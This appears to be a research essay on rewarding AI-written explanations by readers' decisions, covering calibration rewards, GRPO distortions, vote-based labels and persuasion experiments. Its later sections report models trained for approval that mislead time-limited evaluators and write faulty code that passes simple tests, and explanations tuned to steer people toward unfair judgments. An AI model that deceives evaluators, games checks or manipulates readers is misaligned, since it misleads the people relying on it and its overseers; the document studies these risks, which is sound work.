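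The instructions made that more likely by telling readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. The result shows that people can recover well-calibrated probabilities from the text, where many appear as plain percentages. It doesn't show how the paragraphs would affect somebody with knowledge and opinions of their own, such as a housing officer.

Calibration also weakened on unfamiliar material. On biomedical questions with a simulated reader, the calibration gap was 34 percentage points, still smaller than the comparison model's 62.

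Later work has mostly dropped the reader from the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a numerical confidence in it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same formula. If the model is right with probability p, it maximizes its average reward by stating p, which gives an average of p². The reward therefore favors accurate answers and calibrated confidence, but it doesn't measure whether a person who reads the answer ends up with a sensible belief. HD-RL brought human readers back into the training data, though they make a choice instead of giving a probability.

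### When dividing by the standard deviation distorts the target

A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still become poorly calibrated because of the training procedure. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested this with invented questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. They trained a simple model to state the probability of "yes" and rewarded it with the logarithmic score. With GRPO, the model predicted 99%, the highest available probability, in every category where the true rate was above one half, and 1%, the lowest, in every category where it was below. Without GRPO's division by σ, its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated. Both versions guessed the more likely answer equally well, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

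This happens because σ depends on the outcome. Suppose the true rate is 70% and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. Small differences between forecasts change the score more after a "no" than after a "yes", because the logarithm is steeper at 30% than at 70%. The rewards therefore have a larger σ after a "no", and dividing by σ shrinks the penalty for being too confident of "yes".

Ye and colleagues derive the target that this division produces. For an outcome k with true probability gₖ, it is approximately

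g̃ₖ = (gₖ / σₖ) / Σⱼ (gⱼ / σⱼ),

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores when the outcome is k. In this example, the two standard deviations are in the ratio 3 to 7, so the target for "yes" is (0.7 / 3) / (0.7 / 3 + 0.3 / 7) ≈ 84%. Once the forecasts have moved to 84%, the ratio is more lopsided and the target rises to about 93%. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or move them toward the wrong outcome. Ye and colleagues, like Turtel and colleagues, subtract the group's mean but don't divide by its standard deviation.

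HD-RL does use this division. Each of its texts has only one author, but similar-looking texts can have different authors, so the same distortion could arise. In the earlier example, it would push the share of readers who answer "AI" above 70%, toward the 100% that maximizes correct decisions. The division may therefore partly undo the effect of the logarithm and improve readers' accuracy. It would be harmful in linguistic calibration, where a reader is supposed to conclude that the probability is 70%. Band and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, which kept forecasts calibrated in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

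### Where the known answer enters

The two systems use the known answer at some stages and do without it at others.

| Stage | HD-RL | Linguistic calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Building the dataset | Records who wrote each text | Takes answers from a trivia dataset |
| First lessons in expressing doubt | No such stage | Not used; confidence comes from agreement among the model's own paragraphs |
| Training the simulated reader | Not in the formula, but volunteers saw the true author after each decision | Included among the answers to which the simulator learns to assign probabilities |
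| Reward | Determines whether q is p̂ or 1 − p̂ | Determines which probability goes into the logarithm |
| Choosing the final version | Not described as a separate step | Compares calibration on questions with known answers |
| Final test | Determines which decisions were correct | Determines accuracy and calibration |

HD-RL's volunteers learn after every post whether they were right, so they may come to trust some kinds of hint more than others. The simulator's training data therefore already partly reflects the answers, even though the simulator's formula doesn't include them.

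The known answer matters mainly in calculating the reward. Suppose the simulator predicts that 65% of readers will answer "AI" after explanation A and 37% after explanation B. If an AI system wrote the text, A's reward is 1 + ln 0.65 ≈ 0.57 and B's is about 0.01, so training favors A. If we change only the recorded author to "human", keeping the same readers, decisions and simulator, A's reward is −0.05 and B's is 0.54, so training favors B. If the recorded author were wrong for every text, the same procedure would train a model to mislead people, even though the simulator would be just as accurate.

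If nobody records an author, the simulator still predicts 65% and 37%, but neither number is a reward. The trainer could pick an answer and reward explanations that lead readers to it. Shu and colleagues describe a similar method from Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), who used predictions of users' decisions to select explanations that would encourage agreement with an AI's recommendation. Such a system can become very good at producing the chosen decision even if nobody knows whether it is right.

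Linguistic calibration has the same gap. Its simulated reader can estimate that a paragraph leaves people 80% sure of one answer, but a scoring rule can't score that 80% until somebody supplies the outcome. If the trainer always supplies a preferred answer, even a proper scoring rule gives the highest reward when readers are certain of that answer, including when it is wrong.

A trainer could build the same kind of simulator for the tenant's file. Trained on enough housing officers' decisions, it might predict that 70% of officers would answer "unreasonable" after reading one explanation and 45% after reading another. To decide which explanation to reward, the trainer would still have to enter an answer for y in the formula. They could enter the labelers' majority vote as easily as the name of a post's author.

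## What the reward pays for when the answer is a vote

Suppose the trainer enters the labelers' votes where HD-RL enters the true author. Shu and colleagues didn't try this, but their formula is simple enough that we can work out the result. Assume 60% of the labeler pool would call the tenant's conduct "unreasonable", and let q be the share of recipients who give that answer after reading an explanation. A trainer can turn the pool's votes into a reward in several ways, and for each we can calculate which value of q earns the highest reward.

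### Rewards that favor unanimity

The simplest label is the majority's answer. An explanation then earns 1 for each recipient who answers "unreasonable" and 0 for each who doesn't, so its average reward is q. This is highest when every recipient agrees with the majority. HD-RL's reward, 1 + ln q, is also highest at q = 1. Under that formula, an explanation that leaves recipients divided 60–40, like the pool, earns about 0.49, while one that makes them all agree with the majority earns 1.

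A trainer who dislikes ignoring the minority might instead draw one labeler's vote at random each time, and mark the recipient right or wrong against it. The draw is "unreasonable" 60% of the time, which matches a share q of recipients, and "not unreasonable" 40% of the time, which matches the rest. The average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The average reward is also highest at q = 1. If the pool were divided 51–49, the average would be 0.49 + 0.02q, and the highest-scoring explanation would still persuade every recipient to give the majority answer. The reward measures how often a random recipient agrees with a random labeler, and they agree most often when all the recipients give the most common answer. Drawing votes in proportion to the pool therefore does nothing to preserve the minority view among recipients.

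### A reward that favors the pool's split

The result changes if the trainer draws votes at random but scores recipients' choices with a logarithm. When the vote is "unreasonable" the score is ln q, and when it is "not unreasonable" the score is ln(1 − q), so the average is

0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q).

This reward is the soft-label loss with its sign reversed, so it is highest at q = 0.6, but q now describes how readers divide rather than what a model predicts. Training on it shifts readers' opinions until they divide the same way as the pool.

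| Recipients who answer "unreasonable" | Majority label, right or wrong | Random vote, right or wrong | Random vote, average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.46 | −0.865 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.673 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.778 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | −∞ |

The constant and the floor in HD-RL's formula don't change the best value.

A majority label can also behave a little like a random vote when the trainer has thousands of similar files, each with its own small panel. The model can't predict from a file which way its panel voted, so the average log score is best when the share of recipients who answer "unreasonable" equals the chance that a panel's majority does. If 60% of the population would answer "unreasonable", that share is 75% with panels of 11 and 98% with panels of 101, so bigger panels push recipients closer to unanimity.

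The log score depends only on how many recipients give each answer. Suppose that without an explanation, 60 of 100 recipients would side with the neighbor and 40 with the tenant. If the explanation led all 40 to switch to the neighbor and 40 of the 60 to switch to the tenant, the score would be the same as if nobody had switched. If the explanation instead pointed out a diary entry that everyone had missed, and ten more people sided with the neighbor as a result, the score would fall by 0.023.

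RLHF involves a similar choice between keeping the votes and reducing them to a majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, analyze it with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They argue that when labelers really disagree, learning a reward from their comparisons combines conflicting preferences rather than estimating one shared preference. Under idealized conditions, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer a response to a randomly chosen alternative. If the trainer first replaces each comparison with the majority's choice, as many prominent systems do, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes a response wins.

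The two rules can pick different winners, so neither is a neutral summary of what people think. Suppose 100 people rank explanations X, Y and Z. Fifty rank them X > Y > Z, five rank them X > Z > Y, and 45 rank them Y > Z > X. X beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so it wins under the Copeland rule. But people prefer X to a random alternative 55% of the time and Y 70% of the time, so Y has the higher Borda score. Only five people rank Y last, while 45 rank X last.

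### Recipients who differ from the pool

The reward is largest for explanations that change the minds of people who differ most from the pool. Under the average log score, moving readers from 50% to 60% gains 0.020 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Moving them from 30% to 60% gains 0.192, nearly ten times as much for three times the distance. When readers start at a probability q close to the 60% target, the possible gain is about (q − 0.6)² / 0.48, so it grows with the square of the gap.

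Suppose the recipients are housing officers in a student town, where late music is normal and only 30% of them would call the tenant unreasonable. The labelers live in a quiet suburb, and 60% of them call the tenant unreasonable. An explanation that moves the officers to 60% gains 0.192. If the trainer had instead recruited labelers from the student town, and 30% of them had answered "unreasonable", the same explanation would lose 0.184, even though its effect on the officers was the same.

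If recipients and labelers come from the same population and read the same file, about 60% of the recipients will answer "unreasonable" with no explanation at all. That split already gives the best possible average log score, so under this reward an explanation can have positive practical value, in Guo and colleagues' sense, only if the recipients differ from the labelers. If the reward uses the majority label instead, an explanation can still have positive value when the two groups match, since moving the recipients from 60% to unanimity raises ln q by 0.511.

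Some differences between the labelers and the officers are good reasons for the officers to change their answers. The labelers might have read the whole file while the officers skimmed it, or they might have years of experience with noise disputes. Other differences, like living in a suburb, are not good reasons. The gain is 0.192 in either case, so a trainer would need to know a lot about both groups to interpret it. Shu and colleagues collected no demographic information about their volunteers, which did little harm because their label was the true author of a post rather than a vote. Halpern and colleagues list generalizing from the sampled labelers to a broader population of users as one of the distinctive problems of training on human feedback.

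### Forecasting the pool's votes

A trainer could ask recipients to predict the labelers' votes instead of scoring their own opinions of the tenant. Each recipient reads the explanation and states a probability f that a randomly chosen labeler answered "unreasonable". The trainer then draws a vote at random and applies the log score to f. Since 60% of the labelers answered "unreasonable", the average score is 0.6 ln f + 0.4 ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.6.

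The formula is the same as before, except that it no longer contains q. An officer can predict that 60% of labelers sided with the neighbor, earn the highest possible average score, and still decide that those labelers were wrong. If all the officers in the student town predicted 60% but only 30% of them called the conduct unreasonable, the explanation would lose no reward.

How a labeler voted is also a recorded fact, so the trainer can check a forecast of it, just as Band and colleagues check forecasts of trivia answers in linguistic calibration. They assume that the answer to a question doesn't depend on the text the model writes about it, and votes collected before training satisfy that assumption.

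The wording of the question determines what the forecast is about. Suppose 60% of labelers would call some conduct unreasonable. If the trainer asks "How likely is it that a labeler would call this unreasonable?", an answer of 60% is a prediction about other people. If the trainer asks "How likely is it that this conduct was unreasonable?" and uses a vote as the recorded answer, the same reward encourages readers to be 60% confident themselves, even those with good reasons for 10% or 95%.

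Even with careful wording, the forecast replaces the officer's question with a different one, just as a forecast of a tribunal's ruling would. An AI could also get the maximum reward by writing "about 60% of people would call this unreasonable" and giving no reasons. Hearing what the majority thinks may sway some readers, but that doesn't affect the reward, which depends only on the forecast.

### How standardizing pushes readers past the split

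The average log score favors a 60–40 split only if the training procedure preserves that target. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can distort the target, as it does with forecasts. Suppose the trainer draws a single vote for the tenant's file and scores a group of eight explanations against it. Four lead 60% of recipients to answer "unreasonable", and the other four lead 70% to do so.

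If the vote is "unreasonable", the 70% explanations score higher by ln(0.7 / 0.6) ≈ 0.154. If it is "not unreasonable", they score lower by ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.288. The second gap is large enough that they score worse on average (0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023), which keeps readers near 60%. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, with the higher-scoring explanations getting +1 and the lower-scoring ones −1. The 70% explanations then get +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in 40%, for an average advantage of +0.2, so training favors them even though their average log score is worse.

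The same thing happens in a group of eight different values that lie close together. Over a short range the logarithm is almost a straight line, so after the division only each explanation's distance from the group's average is left, counted as a gain after one vote and as an equal loss after the other. The average advantage is about

0.2 × (q − q̄) / s,

where q̄ is the group's average and s is the standard deviation of its values of q. This favors a higher q wherever the group happens to be, at 30%, 60% or 90%. In effect the log score has become a right-or-wrong score, and it pushes recipients toward unanimity. When the values are far apart, more of the logarithm's curve survives. With only two explanations in a group, none of it does, because the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes.

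Bereket and Leskovec observed this effect in forecasts on both the invented questions described earlier and biological data. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its stated probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and about 4 without it, while accuracy was almost identical, at 67% and 68%. Their analysis also supports the point about closeness, since the distortion was negligible when forecasts were spread evenly over all probabilities and grew as they bunched together. They found a similar pattern for the Brier score. The model stated the probabilities itself in both experiments, so the arithmetic suggests the effect extends to readers' choices, but they didn't test this directly.

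The trainer can avoid the distortion by averaging over the votes before standardizing. The 60% explanations then have a reward of −0.673 and the 70% explanations −0.696. Dividing both by the same number can't change their order, so the 60% explanations get +1. If each file has only one vote, the trainer can't average, but can subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this keeps the average update pointing in the right direction and shrinks it only slightly, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight.

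With a right-or-wrong score, averaging before standardizing makes the problem worse. The reward 0.4 + 0.2q has a slope of only 0.2, and a 51–49 pool gives a slope of 0.02, but standardizing removes the slope's size and keeps its direction. A 51–49 pool would then push readers toward unanimity as strongly as a unanimous one.

Forecasts of the pool's votes need the same care. If each group used one drawn vote and the usual division, the model would learn to write explanations that make readers expect a nearly unanimous pool.

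### Whether votes can stand in for the truth

The calculations so far have treated the 40% as people with a different opinion. A defender of majority labels could say that many of them are wrong, in which case moving readers toward the majority moves them toward the truth.

The formula for the random vote supports this defense up to a point. Suppose the tenant's question has a correct answer, labelers find it 60% of the time, and q is the share of recipients who find it. The average reward is again 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when every recipient is right. Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority label would do better still. The average log score would be a bad choice here because it is highest when only 60% of recipients are right. So the trainer can't choose between these rewards on technical grounds. Right-or-wrong scoring makes sense if the minority is mistaken, and the average log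 score does if the minority has a defensible view that should survive among readers.

The best evidence for the defense comes from research on mathematics. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers the same problem many times, and the trainer rewards the answers that match the most common one, without knowing the correct answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained one copy of a small model this way and another on the correct answers. On 500 test problems, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority votes and by 26.2 with correct answers.

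Wilson and colleagues explain that each training step uses a batch of hundreds of problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong labels err in unrelated ways, their effects cancel, and the remaining change favors correct answers. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and the training step still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

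They also prove that if the trainer flips each correct reward at random with probability ε, the average update keeps its direction but its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. When ε = 0.4, this factor is 0.2, which is also the factor that multiplies q in the random-vote reward. Training on votes from a pool whose members err independently 40% of the time would therefore push the model toward the truth with one fifth of the normal strength.

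But the errors must not follow a common rule. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the labels at random, the update still pointed in the correct direction, with a cosine of about 1 (where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). When they flipped the same share according to the length of the response, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it fell to −0.13, so training pushed slightly away from correct answers. They expect majority votes to work badly where people have "widely shared misconceptions".

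Disagreement about values is systematic almost by definition. In the earlier example of 100 noise disputes, the same six labelers sided with the neighbor in all 50 disputes that divided the pool. If the other four were right, the majority label would be wrong 50 times in the same direction, and a larger batch wouldn't cancel the errors. The model would learn to write explanations that favor neighbors whether the six or the four were right, because the labels would be the same.

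Even in mathematics, the gains are limited. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the most common of 64 answers was correct 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) finds that rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers also sharpen whatever the model already prefers, which helps if it tends to be confident when it is right and fails badly if it doesn't. Performance rose and then collapsed with every method tested, though training on small datasets avoided the collapse even when all the initial preferences were wrong.

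As with Condorcet's voters, collecting more votes doesn't correct a wrong majority. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that sampling more answers from a model quickly removes errors caused by chance, but not errors on questions the model usually gets wrong. A trainer generally can't detect these remaining errors without outside information, because a wrong majority can be just as large as a correct one.

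When a wrong answer wins the vote, TTRL can also entrench it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a popular wrong answer makes the model give it more often, which increases its share of the next vote. Harder problems were much more likely to have a wrong majority answer. In an audit of one training run, *TRUER* (2026) found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of the remaining reward errors in the final stage.

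Human labelers usually vote once, before training starts, so the model can't shift their votes the way it can shift its own samples. That protection disappears if people who have read the model's explanations later become labelers. Their votes would partly reflect what the model had persuaded them of, and the next round of training would count those votes as independent support.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses votes only to nominate an answer. The model's most common answer to a mathematical problem goes to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and the matching responses earn a positive reward only if Lean verifies the answer. The method performed about as well on single answers as training on known solutions. It is probably the best way to use majority votes in mathematics, but it depends on having a proof to check.

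No proof will ever arrive for the tenant's file, so JURY-RL would always use its fallback there. When Lean can't verify the most common answer, the method penalizes that answer and rewards the others. Suppose a model answers the tenant's question ten times, six times with "unreasonable" and four with "not unreasonable". If c is the method's penalty setting, each of the six gets −0.24c and each of the four gets +0.36c. In mathematics, this keeps training going until a verifiable answer turns up. On a contested question, it would reward the minority answer every time, only because fewer samples gave it.

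### When the reward pays for persuasion

The reward favors explanations that persuade recipients toward the pool's view when the trainer scores recipients' own answers to the contested question against the pool's votes and nothing apart from those votes shows that the pool tends to be right. An explanation then gets a higher reward only by changing how recipients divide, and the pool's votes determine which division scores highest. With a majority label, or with random votes scored right or wrong, the reward for a single file is highest when all recipients agree with the majority. With the average log score, it is highest when recipients divide as the pool did, so if they already match the pool, moving them in either direction lowers the reward.

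This claim is about what the reward measures, and it doesn't mean that every rewarded explanation is manipulative. Suppose half of the officers would call the tenant unreasonable. One explanation points them to diary entries they had overlooked, and another leaves out the tenant's reply. If both raise the share to 60%, both gain 0.020 under the average log score. If the one that omits the reply raises it to 70% instead, while the other still raises it to 60%, the reward based on a majority label is larger for the explanation that omits the reply.

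The objection fails when the question is about what the people voting think. One example is a request to forecast the labelers' votes. Another is a question about what counts as unreasonable in a housing association whose rules leave that decision to a residents' panel. An officer who applies those rules correctly should reach the panel's answer, even if she thinks the panel is unfair.

The objection to this reward also fails when there is separate evidence that the labelers are right more than half the time and that their errors aren't biased in the same direction. Agreement with those labelers is then a noisy measure of correctness, and an explanation that moves readers toward the labelers' answer usually helps them. On a contested question, this evidence can only be indirect, such as the labelers' record on questions with known answers.

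In practice the evidence is likely to be partial. If the labelers were ten housing specialists who each spent an hour on the file, most people would accept that an officer with three minutes could learn something from their 6–4 vote. But that trust comes from what we know about the specialists. If the ten were friends of the neighbor and split the same way, an explanation that moved officers from 30% to 60% would still gain 0.192 in reward.

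## Evidence that explanations move judgments

Experiments show that explanations can shift people's judgments considerably, including on questions that nobody can settle. If they couldn't, a reward for moving housing officers from 30% to 60% would matter little. When a question has a known answer, such experiments also show whether readers moved toward it.

### Arguments about everyday situations

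In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments written by a language model could change people's judgments on matters of common sense. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they kept the standard answer ("bedroom" in this example) and one other option. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each of the two answers.

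The argument against "bedroom" was that people in many households share bedrooms, so the listener might not have privacy. These circumstances would matter if they were true, but the argument adds no facts about the person in the question.

American raters recruited online scored each answer from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely") after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, giving 3,000 ratings. The ratings from people who saw no argument came from an earlier study.

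| Questions and answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, standard answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social, other option | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, standard answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, other option | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

The largest change was on the social questions, where the scores of standard answers fell by 1.39 points after arguments against them. Some of that fall could come from differences between the new raters and those in the earlier study. Comparing only the new ratings avoids this problem. In those ratings, standard answers to the social questions scored 1.12 points lower with an argument against them than with an argument for them. On the general questions, the difference was 0.63 points.

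Arguments for the standard answers also lowered those answers' ratings, so an explanation can evidently have the opposite effect from the one its writer intended. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers may infer that it is only plausible.

On the social questions, the other options with an argument in their favor scored 2.81, slightly higher than the standard answers with an argument against them. The raters judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between the two. Still, a writer who controlled which argument people read could apparently erase their usual preference for the standard answer.

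These questions have no resolution in the sense used here. The standard answer is supposed to be the one that people agree is most plausible, so it is a kind of vote, though a much less divided one than the vote on the tenant's file. We can't say whether raters who moved away from this common opinion also moved away from the truth. The result also matters for collecting labels, since labelers who read such arguments before voting would probably vote differently.

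### More agreement without more accuracy

When the answers are known, researchers can check whether a shift in judgment helped. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a class. Each person made 20 decisions and saw a prediction from GPT-4o for each one. The predictions were right about 67% to 76% of the time. One group saw only the predictions, while the others also read explanations in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

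People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The evidence for this effect was weaker with persuasive explanations, and reliance seemed to drop with the extreme ones, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups (p = 0.44). The researchers had predicted that more persuasive language would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but the results did not fully support either prediction.

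People can follow an AI more often without being right more often. Suppose a participant follows it on two more of the 20 questions, one where it is right and one where it is wrong. Reliance rises by ten percentage points, but the participant gains one correct answer and loses another. Something like this seems to have happened. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on the AI's wrong predictions.

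They could see this only because they had the students' grades and the people's incomes. Without those records, a trainer might enter the AI's prediction as the correct answer. Answers would then be scored by whether they matched the AI's, and the participant in the example would appear to have improved by ten points. Entering a majority vote instead would similarly make following the majority look like improvement.

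Wen and colleagues observed a more serious failure when they trained models for approval. They trained one model on ordinary user preferences and another on the judgments of people who had evaluated answers and arguments with no time limit. The better feedback didn't prevent the problem. After training, evaluators with three minutes per question accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. They misjudged 58.5% of all answers, which is worse than chance.

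The same thing happened with computer programs. The researchers noticed that people check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest. After this training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of the faulty programs, up from 29.6%, although they spent slightly longer on each program. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

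For comparison, the researchers also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the misleading behavior came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A trainer working on the tenant's file can't run that comparison, because there is no settled answer to use as the reward.

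These experiments used models that are no longer current, but a rise in approval or agreement is still weak evidence that readers are deciding better.

### Explanations altered to produce a chosen decision

A trainer can also pick a decision in advance and look for an explanation that produces it. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, did this with numerical explanations, which score how much each feature of a case counted toward an AI's recommendation. For example, the AI might recommend "will reoffend" and score the number of earlier offenses highly.

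Researchers recorded the decisions of 272 people on four tasks and trained a small neural network to predict those decisions. They then adjusted the explanation's scores step by step to raise the network's predicted probability of the decision they wanted. The AI's recommendation stayed the same, and the scores still had to add up in its favor. HD-RL also uses a simulated reader, but to train a model that writes explanations.

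One experiment deliberately steered people toward unfair judgments. When people predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, the altered scores steered them toward "yes" for Black defendants and "no" for white ones. Their false alarms became significantly more unequal between the two groups than those of people who saw standard explanations. The researchers found a similar effect when people guessed the incomes of men and women. When people looked for bias in political texts, the biased texts they missed were split more unequally between the two parties. The evidence was weaker for a task about toxic comments.

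In another experiment, the target was a best guess that combined people's unaided judgments with the AI's recommendation. People who saw these altered scores became more accurate on three of the four tasks. So the technique can help or harm, depending on who picks the target. In both experiments, participants found the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones, so asking them for their opinion would not have exposed the manipulation.

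Researchers can check income and reoffending against records, but whether a text is biased or toxic is a matter of judgment, so "accuracy" on the bias and toxicity tasks means agreement with the dataset's labels. On the bias task, the well-meant version brought readers closer to those labels, which Li and Yin count as an improvement. It may have been one, if the people behind the labels were better judges of bias than the readers. We can't tell from the experiment, because it compares the readers only with the labels.

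### Opinions on public policy

Some of the largest experiments on contested questions come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK public policy. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

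The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. Practicing against the AI and reviewing their own transcripts didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

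Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. If the 70% of housing officers who would have sided with the tenant changed their minds at the 48% rate, and the other 30% kept their view, the share calling the tenant's conduct unreasonable would rise from 30% to about 64%. This is probably an upper estimate, because a written explanation is much shorter than a 14-minute conversation and officers may be harder to move than survey participants. But it suggests that a shift from 30% to 60% is plausible.

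The researchers told the AI systems to persuade people by giving them information. A model trained on votes would receive no such instruction, but its reward would still favor persuading readers who disagreed with the pool.

### Reasons and mere influence

This isn't necessarily bad, since explanations are supposed to change people's minds. If a housing officer has overlooked an entry in the neighbor's diary, she should reconsider when she reads about it in an explanation. Rewarding an AI for changing her mind may then reward it for giving her good reasons.

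To assess that defense, we need to separate persuasion by reasons from mere influence. Marusich and colleagues use definitions from social science that don't make this distinction. They define persuasion as intentional, non-coercive influence through language, which covers both an honest summary of the tenant's file and a slanted one.

An explanation persuades by reasons when it changes a judgment by supplying something relevant to the question, and the new judgment depends on it. For example, the officer would change her answer back if she learned that someone had invented the diary entry. An explanation merely influences when it works through something that could support the opposite answer just as well, such as a confident tone, length, or silence about one side's case. Most explanations probably do both. Comparing ratings from before and after an explanation can't separate the two effects,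 but we can check whether true claims move people more than false ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the source of the AI systems' advantage. The systems replied almost instantly with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12.

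They then compared 13 groups of AI and human persuaders. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants also had little idea when they were hearing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

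People may still have considered the content, since hearing more claims gave them more chances to find the one argument that mattered to them. Or they may have taken a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be mere influence. The researchers mention both possibilities but can't tell from their data which is right. In either case, participants responded to what looked like reasons without being able to tell which ones were true.

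A test with known answers gives the defense more support. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 disputed claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half held skeptical ones. In one version, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned side over three rounds and answered the judge's questions. The assigned side was wrong about half the time.

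| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judge switched to the adviser's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

The adviser won over more than three quarters of the mistaken judges when it argued for the right answer, and half of the correct judges when it argued against it. It was therefore more persuasive when it was right, as we would expect if reasons mattered. But it argued against more correct judges than mistaken ones, so it talked judges out of a right answer in 71 sessions and into one in 62. Across all sessions, including those where adviser and judge agreed from the start, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. A reward for persuading the judge would have counted all 133 conversions equally.

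### Hearing the other side

A shift in judgment caused by good reasons should hold up reasonably well when someone argues the opposite. Rahman and colleagues tested this by adding a second AI that argued for the other side, and the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

Among judges with mainstream views, about 60% gave up a correct answer when a single adviser argued against it. Only about 13% did after a debate, in which one side also argued against the correct answer. A reply evidently prevents many of the shifts that a false argument causes on its own. Judges with skeptical views were 69.0% accurate after debates and 64.3% accurate after hearing one adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Even with debates, three in ten final judgments were wrong.

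Results on the common-sense questions were more mixed. Arguments for the weaker options had raised their ratings by almost half a point, but the gain disappeared when raters also read the arguments against them. With both arguments, the standard answers still scored 0.75 points lower than with none on the social questions and 0.65 points lower on the general ones. One reason may be that the arguments for the standard answers were poor, since they lowered ratings too. How much of a shift survives opposing arguments depends partly on how good those arguments are.

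Presenting both sides also shifts judgments. On the social questions, the gap between the standard answer and the other option was 1.77 points without arguments and 0.97 with arguments on both sides. When a model writes one argument for and one against each answer, it can make the answers seem more evenly matched than people would otherwise judge them to be.

In the COVID-19 experiment, researchers could count some changes of mind as improvements because experts had checked the claims, but this isn't possible for moral questions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions. They first asked four language models each question several times, in different wordings, to find which side each model leaned toward. The models then argued both for and against their own leanings, and another language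 model judged the debates.

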